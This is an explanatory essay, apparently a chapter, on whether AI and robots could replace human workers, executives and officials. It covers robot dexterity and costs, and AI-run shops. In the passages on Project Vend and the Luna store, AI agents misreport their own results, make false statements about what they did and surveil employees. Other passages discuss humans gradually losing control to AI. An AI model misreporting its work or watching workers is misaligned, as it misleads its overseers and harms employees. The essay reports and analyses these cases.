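Replacing everyone would take machines that can do both physical work and office work. A freight company could use AI for all its paperwork and phone calls and still need people to load its lorries. The data centre that ran the AI would need electricians, and its chips would depend on miners, builders and technicians who repair the machines in chip factories. Patients would still need someone to lift them out of bed. As long as AI could do all the office work but none of this physical work, firms and governments would still need a great deal of human labour, and the argument that they could do without most people would fail.

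### Self-sufficient AI

The hardest test is whether machines could keep going without people. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls AI that could do this "self-sufficient". It would have the mines, factories, power stations and robots to maintain itself and keep growing in numbers. If a plague killed every human, it would repair whatever broke, keep the electricity on and dig up quartz to make more chips.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when such AI will exist. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

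Human extinction probably depends on robots being able to do the physical work, because machines that killed everyone before then would soon stop working. Unemployment and loss of control could come earlier, since AI could take over most jobs and decisions while the machines still needed millions of people to maintain them.

Lee's main evidence is how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's robots, which were boxes on wheels, delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. They needed no major hardware breakthrough, and Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance takes too much labour and that profits are thin. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but he expects the company to need years to build enough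 of them and get permission to run them.

These examples may make Lee too pessimistic about robots in general. Delivering lunch doesn't earn much, so investors had little reason to hurry. A robot that could work in any factory would attract far more money.

### Brains or bodies

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but most are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is that their AI isn't good enough. If she is right, better software could make existing robots useful, and robotics could progress almost as fast as AI. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also a long way behind, and every improvement to a body means designing, testing and building new hardware.

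Some recent evidence supports Cotra. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity, though not in sensitivity. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did not design for robots, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics company Pantograph and has a commercial interest in such forecasts, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind.

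Public performances are weaker evidence. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* describes a gala in Beijing in February 2026 where robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed martial arts. Robots can learn such routines in a simulation, where they rehearse a movement many times in seconds. Jim Fan, who directs robotics at Nvidia, compares these robots to a blind gymnast, who performs impressively until a kerb or a child is in the way.

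Lee says that dancing is easier for a robot than picking something up without crushing it, which takes exactly the right amount of force. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, also says that robots have yet to master force and inertia. A robot needs hardware to feel a force and software to respond to it, so this problem involves both sides of the debate.

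Durability is more clearly a problem of bodies. Lee says a prototype costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. A cut finger heals, but a worn motor in a robot's elbow may have to go back to the factory. He thinks matching the body might take a technology quite different from steel and plastic. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build airliners but not a machine that lands on a branch as efficiently as a bird.

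Cotra replies that very capable AI might invent that technology, for example by directing lab research on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Nobody can test this yet, and she and Lee disagree about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could make such discoveries. Their disagreement about ordinary robots is easier to check.

### Whether robots can learn without touch

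In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks gives the most detailed argument that robots' hands will hold them back. He has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money.

Brooks criticizes the plan of companies such as Tesla and Figure to train robots on videos of people using their hands, much as language models learn from text. He argues that earlier successes with this kind of learning depended on engineers who first put the data into a suitable form. Speech recognition programs, for example, split sound into bands of frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Video doesn't capture what the fingers feel, and nobody has developed comparable methods for recording, storing and replaying touch.

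A lot of information is missing. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, though she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

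His readers raised several objections:

- A robot could use other sensors, such as infrared and ultrasound, to make up for poor touch. Brooks answered that he had no quarrel with this and was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras.
- A woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that someone without touch can't reach into a bag and find the right object unseen, which many factory jobs require.
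- A slow robot could still be useful because it can work day and night. Brooks said his argument was about whether robots could learn the tasks at all, not about their speed.
- Sceptics once said that no machine could master language from text alone, and they were wrong. The reader who pointed this out added that language models had the whole internet to learn from, while robots have nothing similar.

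The shortage of data may not last. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, training a general-purpose robot model typically takes tens of millions of hours of data from real machines, and only about 500,000 usable hours exist. But 10,000 robots working eight hours a day for 300 days would record 24 million hours in a year. That would be enough data, but it would not answer Brooks's objection unless the robots also recorded what they touched.

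The best test so far comes from a Xiaomi car factory. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports the company's claim that its robots' success rate in feeding nuts to an assembly station rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July. People succeed about 99% of the time. The robots also sort flexible plastic panels, with 90% success, and use force sensors to adjust their position when a panel catches. The need for force sensors fits Brooks's view that cameras are not enough, but progress has been faster than his timetable suggests.

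A small difference in success rates can mean a lot of extra work. At 76 seconds a cycle, an eight-hour shift has about 379 cycles, so the robot fails nearly eight times and a person fewer than four. If sorting panels took as long, a robot with a 90% success rate would fail about every 13 minutes, and somebody would have to stay nearby. Unfamiliar situations are harder still. Леви reports in *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод* that Xiaomi says its robots now handle about 63% of them, up from 37%.

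Care work also requires robots that are safe to touch. Today's walking robots use powerful motors to stay upright, and their legs can swing violently if they fall. Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy, so a full-sized one can do far more damage than the small ones in many videos. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away. A reader involved with Agility Robotics' Digit robot replied that factories can keep robots in separate work areas until they are safer. That may suit a warehouse, but it wouldn't work for care tasks that require contact, such as washing a patient.

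### What humanoid robots do now

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). More than 60% went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Factories took 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. Counterpoint's count for the first nine months passed 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Most of the latest growth came from places such as theme parks and shops, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

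Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, describes the market very differently. It counts 19,100 robots in the first half of the year and says more than 70% had industrial or commercial uses, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The accounts probably differ because "commercial" includes robots that greet visitors or perform for them. Such robots may replace receptionists and entertainers, but they are poor evidence that robots can mine or build.

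In July, the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reported that Agibot, the largest maker, expected to ship between 40,000 and 50,000 units this year. Counterpoint's figures suggest it shipped only about 14,000 in the first nine months. Agibot also says its first factory workstation took about four months to set up, while later copies took one or two weeks. If other factories have the same experience, installation would be a smaller obstacle than making the robots work well.

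Robots are still slow at most factory tasks. The Chinese robot maker UBTech says its Walker S2 is only 30% to 50% as productive as a person and hopes to reach 80% by 2027, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. At the Chinese car-parts maker ZhaoFeng, a robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The maker of a clothing-factory robot says the machine loads cloth at 20% to 30% of human efficiency, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026).

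Customers do pay for some of this work. Alliancy's *Robots humanoïdes* reports Agility's claims that its robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites and that it has over $300 million in orders for its next model. About 33 full-time employees would work that many hours in a year. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a robot made by Figure worked for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded 90,000 metal parts. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* points out that the robot did the same task the whole time, in a space prepared for it, while the people around it switched between jobs and dealt with the unexpected.

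Nobody publishes the figure that matters most to Lee, how long a robot works before it breaks down. City News Service says the ZhaoFeng robots meet the required standard but doesn't give the number. In a year, about a dozen of them ran for around 1,000 hours and handled 60,000 parts. At 40 seconds a part, loading 60,000 parts takes less than 700 hours, so the 1,000 hours must be the total for all the robots. Each robot would then have averaged less than 100 hours, far too little to show how durable it is.

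Some robots also have hidden human help. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* notes that Tesla's Optimus turned out to depend on people after its early publicity. In *A startup taught humanoid robots to retrieve packages, climb stairs*, Jacobs reports that Flexion, a Swiss company, says its software lets a robot fetch a package, use stairs and a lift, unpack the contents and put them in a drawer with nobody steering. A customer can't judge from one successful demonstration how often the robot would fail. Remote control can also be a business in itself, and some companies already pay workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots. When a local courier loses a job this way, part of the work goes to someone elsewhere.

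### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot's price has to be spread over its working life and adjusted for its speed:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (price ÷ working hours + maintenance + supervision) ÷ speed relative to a person

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and lasts 12,000 hours, so its purchase price comes to $2.50 per hour of use. Maintenance costs another $2.50 an hour and supervision $3, enough for one $30-an-hour technician to watch ten robots. The total is $8 an hour. If the robot works half as fast as a person, the employer pays $16 for the work a person would do in an hour. If this slower robot lasts only 1,000 hours, the same work costs $71.

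Current prices vary with what they include. Figures from the research firm IDC that CGTN (2026) reports imply an average of about $24,000 in 2025, but that includes small robots unsuited to factories. Hindustan Times gives about $50,000 for a capable machine from a large Chinese maker. A complete system for a factory costs between 2.2 and 4.9 million Czech crowns, or very roughly $100,000 to $230,000, according to a study that Centrum.cz cites. The table keeps the same guesses for maintenance and supervision, and uses a speed of 40% for today's robots:

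| Price | Working life | Speed | Cost per robot-hour | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 12,000 hours | 50% | $8.00 | $16 |
| $30,000 | 1,000 hours | 50% | $35.50 | $71 |
| $50,000 | 12,000 hours | 40% | $9.67 | $24 |
| $50,000 | 1,000 hours | 40% | $55.50 | $139 |
| $50,000 | 12,000 hours | 80% | $9.67 | $12 |
| $100,000 | 12,000 hours | 40% | $13.83 | $35 |

A robot's working life is the least certain number. Reflex, an American robot maker, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend every two seconds, they would last about 11,000 hours, but a motor or a hand could fail much sooner.

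Whether these costs are low enough for robots to replace workers depends on local wages. A $50,000 robot working at 40% of human speed costs less than a $30-an-hour worker if it lasts more than about 7,700 hours, which is nearly four years on a single shift but less than a year if it runs day and night. Compared with an $8-an-hour worker, the robot would cost more even if it were free to buy, because maintenance and supervision alone cost almost $14 for the amount of work a person does in an hour. This is a problem for robot makers in China, where many factory workers cost less than $10 an hour. The calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes, which an employer would have to add for each task.

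Making robots cheaper would lower the cost of their work less than making them faster. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that the price of machines that move real loads might eventually fall by a factor of four, far less than the price of computing has fallen. Such a cut, from $50,000 to $12,500, would lower the cost per human-equivalent hour from $24 to about $16, while doubling the robot's speed would lower it to $12. Unitree's average price has already dropped 72% in two years, close to the 75% Brooks describes, though part of the drop may come from selling more small models.

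If the technician could watch only two robots, the $24 would become $54. Better AI could make the robots faster and let each technician watch more of them, so the arithmetic partly supports Cotra's emphasis on brains, provided the robots' bodies last long enough.

### How long it would take to build enough robots

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human worker to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass a billion in the 17th year, which is within Lee's estimate.

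Production is already past that starting point. Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 robots in 2026. If shipments then doubled every year, the total shipped would pass 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2040. If they tripled every year, as they roughly did in 2026, the total would reach a billion in 2035. IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, which means almost doubling every year from its 2025 figure. A billion robots could do a large share of the world's physical work, since a robot that works at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in eight.

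Doubling can't go on indefinitely, however. If it continued until 2040, factories would have to make more than 800 million robots that year, about nine times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year. The huge amounts of metal, batteries and factory space required would be hard to supply unless robots could by then build the mines and factories.

Cotra asked Lee whether a clear trend in production would justify extrapolating it, as people do for solar panels. Lee agreed that output and cost become predictable once production takes off, but said reliability does not. He noted that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

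Lee also said that a rapid increase in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number rose rapidly in 2026, which supports Cotra's forecast by Lee's test. The evidence would be stronger if most of the robots did useful work and their makers published repair records.

Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs more cheaply, while a person carries parts to them and repairs them. Fast progress in robotics without many humanoids would support his view. A fixed robotic arm can finish a cycle in as little as 10 seconds, far faster than the humanoids at ZhaoFeng. Factories still want humanoids for production lines that change often, and for old buildings where rebuilding the line around a fixed robot can cost more than the robot. Cotra would also count specialised machines as progress. She wants someone to map every step in making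 chips and electricity, and to track how many people AI still needs.

### If computing power runs short

Physical work might also stay with people because robots need too much computing power. Restrepo's model assumes that AI can do any work if it has enough. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds the observation that walking through a crowded room or handling a soft object, which people find easy, can take a computer far more calculation than mathematics does. In his version, people go on doing part of an essential physical task if

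computing power needed to replace an hour of work × hours of work needed > the most computing power there will ever be

In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21 operations and the economy needs a billion hours of it a year, so machines need 10^30 operations a year to take over that work. The supply starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows by about 22% annually. Machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. In between, workers receive half of all income, because the example gives physical work half the weight in production.

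The 92-year figure rests on a unit error. Bara cites 10^22 operations per second as the capacity of the world's AI computers, then uses it as the total for a year. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the correct starting point is roughly 3 × 10^29 operations per year, and machines could take over the physical work in less than six years. But a billion hours is the work of only about 500,000 people. Replacing all the world's 3.6 billion workers on the same assumptions would take about 50 years, or 15 if computing power doubled annually, so the example can't be used to predict dates.

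Bara's other result doesn't depend on those numbers. If some essential physical task is impossible for machines no matter how much computing power they have, workers keep a fixed share of income for ever. This is because his formula multiplies mental and physical work together, so plenty of one makes the other more valuable:

output = technology × mental work^0.5 × physical work^0.5

This result would no longer hold if a robot could do the last essential task with any finite amount of computation, as long as computing power kept growing. At Bara's growth rate, each time better software cut the computation a task needs tenfold, robots could do it 11.5 years sooner. It is hard to see why any task would need infinite computation, since human brains control human hands with a limited amount of energy. Bara's model is more convincing as an account of a long delay than of a permanent limit, though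 the delay could turn out to be short.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even capable robots would need practical knowledge to do the work. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He points to the thousands of people in Taiwan who know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

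Cotra gives two reasons why AI might cope. Companies could train AI systems on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating valuable work is profitable. AI might also become such a good learner that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. People would have to do the same in Lee's example, but AI systems could share whatever any one of them learned.

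The profit motive is strongest in chip factories, where Cotra expects demand to exceed supply. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that it is weaker for the thousands of suppliers further back in the supply chain. A company that makes one obscure valve may never find it worthwhile to train a robot on its methods. Cotra therefore relies on general-purpose robots that can learn many such jobs, so her forecast still depends on how quickly the AI that controls robots improves.

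### When AI directs human hands

AI could run an economy by directing human workers before robots can do all the physical work. Cotra asked Lee to imagine workers who wear head-mounted cameras and follow an AI system's instructions through earpieces. They would need no special training, because the AI would supply the knowledge. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost.

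Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people the robots would need. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks the number would be closer to tens of millions, because the tasks left to people are spread across so many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also need tens of millions of people, but nobody has counted them.

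The number of people still needed matters because they can refuse to work. Tens of millions of workers could stop the machines by going on strike. A few hundred or a few thousand would be much easier to threaten or bribe, which is why Cotra particularly worries about the stage when so few are needed.

Lee hopes that people would refuse to take orders from an AI system, but many might accept them if the pay were good enough. Delivery drivers and warehouse workers already spend much of their day following instructions from software, although human managers can still overrule it.

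## Whether executives and governments would hand over their own jobs

A manager who replaces ten clerks with an AI system may earn a bonus, but if she replaces herself she loses her salary. A minister can likewise boast of a smaller civil service but gains nothing by abolishing his own post. Competition doesn't remove people at the top the way it removes clerks, because those at the top would have to decide to give up their own jobs. Someone else, such as shareholders, business rivals, voters or foreign enemies, has to force them.

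Shareholders have the most direct means of replacing a reluctant chief executive with AI. Suppose the hammer company is worth $100 million under its chief executive and would be worth $120 million if an AI system ran it. An investor could buy the company for $110 million, dismiss her and gain $10 million. The investor might pay her $2 million to leave quietly, and many executives have contracts that promise such a payment after a takeover. She can block this only if she controls the votes, as some founders do. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, though he owns a much smaller part of the company. Rivals put pressure on her more slowly, by taking her customers until the owners or the bank lose patience.

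Nobody can buy a country this way, and voters who dismiss a president elect another person. Few voters seem to want an AI in office instead, although 51% of Europeans in a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain favoured giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm. When the businessman Steve Endacott ran for the British Parliament in 2024 as "AI Steve", promising to be guided by an AI system that talked to voters, he got 179 votes. The main pressure on governments to hand over their jobs would therefore have to come from enemies.

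### Advice, delegation, approval and removal

An executive could hand over her job in any of four senses. At the hammer company, they would look like this when someone has to buy steel:

- Advice: the AI system recommends a supplier, and the chief executive makes up her own mind.
- Delegation: the system chooses suppliers within limits she has set, such as $50,000 an order, and she can take the decision back.
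- Approval without understanding: she signs every order but can't judge any of them, and wouldn't know what to do instead if she refused.
- Removal: the company abolishes her post, and nobody signs.

An executive's interests clearly conflict with AI taking over her work only when it means she is removed from her job. Getting advice from AI and delegating decisions to it save her time and may raise her bonus, and signing AI-written orders she doesn't understand lets her earn a salary with little effort. An executive who wants to keep her position therefore has little reason to resist losing control as long as she keeps her title, and everyone at the top could lose power this way while still holding their jobs.

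When an executive delegates purchasing to an AI system, delegation turns into blind approval once nobody at the company could do the buying without it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell when this had happened, because an executive who has accepted all of the system's last 1,000 recommendations either has an excellent system or has stopped checking.

### The case for replacing top managers first

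Most discussion of AI and management concerns junior managers, but Herzog (2026), in *A modest proposal for the use of AI*, half seriously suggests replacing the most senior executives first. She argues that team leaders know their colleagues and see the work, while top managers decide from summaries that other people have prepared, with the options already laid out. An AI system's lack of a body or emotional intelligence would matter little for such abstract decisions.

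One of her readers recalled a general manager at General Electric who had to decide on a design change while worrying about being late for golf. He told his staff to find out how much the change would save in manufacturing and how much it would cost to redraw the plans, and said he would decide once he had the numbers. The reader thought a rat could learn to do this by choosing the larger of two piles of beans.

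However, comparing two numbers is the easy part of an executive's job, which also includes appointing people, persuading lenders and deciding which questions staff should investigate. Herzog says replacing top managers would save much more than replacing the people who do the actual work, which is true per person but usually not in total. If a company pays ten executives $5 million each and 20,000 workers $50,000 each, the executives cost $50 million and the workers $1 billion. Replacing one worker in twenty would save as much as replacing all the executives.

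Shareholders would have a stronger reason to replace executives if AI made better decisions. If the same company were worth $50 billion, decisions that raised its value by 1% would add $500 million, ten times the executives' combined annual pay. Decisions that lowered it by 1% would cost just as much, so shareholders would want good evidence that AI decided better before replacing anyone.

Herzog herself says it won't happen. Another reader pointed out that even if it did, someone would have to choose the AI system, adjust it and decide what information to give it. That person would be the real top management, and could blame the system when things went wrong. On this view, replacing the executives gives their power to other people, at least while somebody can still change the system.

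### Businesses that AI has run

Evidence about AI in charge of a whole business comes from simulations and small shops. In a 2024 Harvard Business Review article, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues described a game that imitated the American car industry. Players tried to raise their company's market value without being dismissed by a simulated board. The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the best of 344 human players, who included students and bank executives. GPT-4o did better on most measures, but it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a pandemic, so the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. The game favoured GPT-4o by leaving out most of an executive's work with other people.

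Real customers are harder to deal with. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent was told to make a profit by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

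Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and extra vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits.

The experimenters also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop just as much. In one message, it understated the gap between sales and the quarterly target by $64, by its own figures. On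 some nights, the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence".

Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money despite its chief executive. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots. An owner who wants AI managers to catch each other's mistakes would do better to use systems that make different ones.

Both agents were still easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the AI chief executive's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius then confused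 naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected. People had to step in each time, and they also made the purchases and stacked the shelves. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested a vending agent in their newsroom quickly manipulated it too, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, according to Blooloop, and it advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. It also made mistakes with work schedules, and Bloomberg reported another error in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store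 and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, says Luna made false statements about what it had done, watched its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. The employees had some protection because, as Fortune (2026) reports, their legal employer was Andon Labs, which guaranteed their pay. Andon Labs had also signed the lease. Luna had therefore replaced the shop's manager, but the shop's owners still carried the legal responsibility and the losses.

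These trials are too small to show how AI would run a large company, and none compared an AI-run shop with a similar one run by a person. They do show that owners will delegate a manager's decisions when little money is at stake. But Andon Labs had an unusual reason to delegate, because it wanted to learn from the failures.

### Workers who become supervisors

In larger companies, AI has mostly changed work below the executive level. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on an MIT study, partly funded by Google, of more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where these companies used generative AI, people did less of the work themselves and spent more time supervising it. Some customer service agents, for example, went from talking to customers to overseeing a chatbot's conversations. Armstrong and Shah compare this to machinists who stopped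 operating a mill by hand and began watching it follow a computer program.

Supervising jobs vary in quality. Operators in nuclear power stations have interesting, well-paid work, while people who watch automated machines in factories often earn little. The study found no consistent effect on the skills workers needed. Some tools were meant to let beginners do expert work, and others demanded at least as much expertise as before. Employers had considerable freedom in which kind of job they created.

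Some companies in the study had AI predict what their experts would say, based on what those experts had written. A chief executive who relied on these predictions to make decisions would need fewer meetings, but she might not find out that an engineer had recently changed his mind or learned something new.

The study is evidence that people have so far moved up from doing tasks to overseeing them, but it can't show whether they will remain overseers. The companies were early adopters, and most of the evidence comes from interviews. A supervisor who understands the work can delegate it safely, but one who has never done it may only be able to approve it.

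### What company law requires

Some laws require companies to keep humans at the top. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, requires every director to be human, as *How to Count AIs* notes. Germany has the same rule for members of a company's management board. Australia requires directors to be people aged at least 18. Britain requires only one human director, so the others can be companies.

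These rules do more to keep humans in directors' posts than to keep them in control, because directors may rely on advice and delegate most decisions. In 1985 Delaware's supreme court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, without having read the agreement. That ruling made it risky for directors to approve what they didn't understand. A year later, however, the state let companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies did so. Directors who approved whatever an AI system proposed might therefore face little personal risk, provided they acted in good faith.

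There may also be ways around the rules. *How to Count AIs* cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that software can control some kinds of legal entity through private agreements. The paper goes further and proposes a new kind, the "algorithmic corporation" or "A-corp", which people would own but AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to register publicly, so that a court could find a person behind an AI system that caused harm.

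An A-corp would act through digital keys. The owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited keys to other AI systems. At the hammer company, one agent might be allowed to look up steel prices but not buy anything, while another could spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check the key before accepting an order, and the record would show who had authorised the order. This would make delegation much easier to trace than in an ordinary company, where an executive may forget or deny what she approved.

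But being able to trace a decision doesn't mean being able to control it. The proposal assumes that people can't fully monitor their AI agents. It predicts that an A-corp's goals would generally match those of its senior AI managers, because they would share power only with systems with the same goals. The owner's goals might be different. Owners would also normally lose no more than they had invested, which would encourage people to use A-corps but give them less reason to monitor the managers. The proposal would remove the posts of director and chief executive but keep human owners, whose influence would depend on whether their AI managers served them.

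### AI in public office

No government has given an AI system the full powers of a minister. Albania appeared to come closest in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a system called Diella as a minister. Diella began as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over awarding public contracts and make the process entirely free of corruption. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

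The legal powers stayed with Rama, whom the president's decree made responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The government did not explain at the time how people would oversee Diella or stop someone from manipulating it. If Diella did decide on contracts, whoever wrote its instructions and chose its data would strongly influence who won them. Power might then shift from ministries to the prime minister's office, much as Herzog's reader expected in companies.

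Other governments have openly limited AI to advice. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Also in 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked AI models for a second opinion, and critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT.

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it revealed only afterward that ChatGPT had written it. The law was short enough for the councillors to read and understand, so they had not lost control of it. With a thousand-page tax law, they might have had to trust the system that wrote it, though many legislators already vote on long bills they haven't read.

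None of these leaders gave up his own position. Rama used AI to take decisions away from officials below him. That fits leaders' motives, since distrust of the civil service is a good reason to automate its work but not their own.

### Speed in war

War is the most plausible reason for leaders to give up decisions they would rather keep. If one side speeds up by handing decisions to machines, as in the argument CBS News describes, the other has to follow.

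Governments have already handed some decisions over to machines. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 15 kilometres away, and the missile travels at 300 metres a second, it will hit the ship in 50 seconds. A crew that takes 40 seconds to decide whether to fire has only 10 seconds left to shoot it down. Navies therefore have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, though a commander still decides when to switch that mode on.

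Presidents usually have more time to make their decisions. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and preparing an invasion takes weeks. Speed would be a reason to remove a president from such decisions only if events moved faster, for example if automated forces responded to one another so quickly that a border incident became a war before anyone could stop it. It would also have to be true that leaders couldn't write good enough rules in advance, and that fast decisions would be right often enough to be worth having.

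Two past errors show why the last assumption matters. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. The batteries' crews could have intervened but had very little time. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An automatic counterattack would have been faster but disastrous. Better AI might make fewer such errors than people, but nobody can test it in a real nuclear crisis.

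Speed also matters less to a country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike. If its submarines can retaliate a day later, an enemy gains little by attacking before the country's leaders can respond. Nuclear powers have built forces that are hard to destroy partly for this reason, and such forces give leaders an alternative to automating their own decisions.

### Whether leaders could agree to keep control

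In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that competition would push the most powerful people aside. He expects only a few governments and AI companies to matter, which may mean only a few dozen people. If engineers had solved alignment, AI advisers would truthfully warn these people when they were about to lose control. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to respond.

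A simple game shows how this could work. Suppose two governments each gain 3 points a year while both keep people in charge of their armed forces. One that secretly automates its forces gains 5 points that year. The other then finds out and does the same, and both get 1 point a year from then on. If a leader gives next year p times as much weight as this year, keeping the agreement pays when

3 / (1 − p) ≥ 5 + p / (1 − p)

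This is true if p is at least one half, so even a fairly impatient leader would keep the agreement. If cheating stays hidden for five years, p has to be at least 0.87. If an early lead lets the cheater win for good, it gets 5 points every year, and even the most patient leader would do better by cheating. Davidson's reply therefore depends on leaders being able to detect cheating before it gives anyone a permanent advantage.

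An agreement is also less likely to hold when it has more parties. If each party independently had a 95% chance of keeping its word, all parties would do so about 90% of the time in a group of two, but only about 36% of the time in a group of twenty.

Davidson gives several reasons why coordination might fail. It could involve hundreds of people across about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. Some might refuse a deal that would benefit them because they considered the other side evil. Checking could also be circular, because one country's AI system would have to inspect the training data and code of another's to be sure it would keep a promise, but the second country wouldn't allow this for fear that the inspecting system might pass on its secrets. Even the advisers might not be truthful if AI companies found that customers preferred flattery and then fooled themselves as well.

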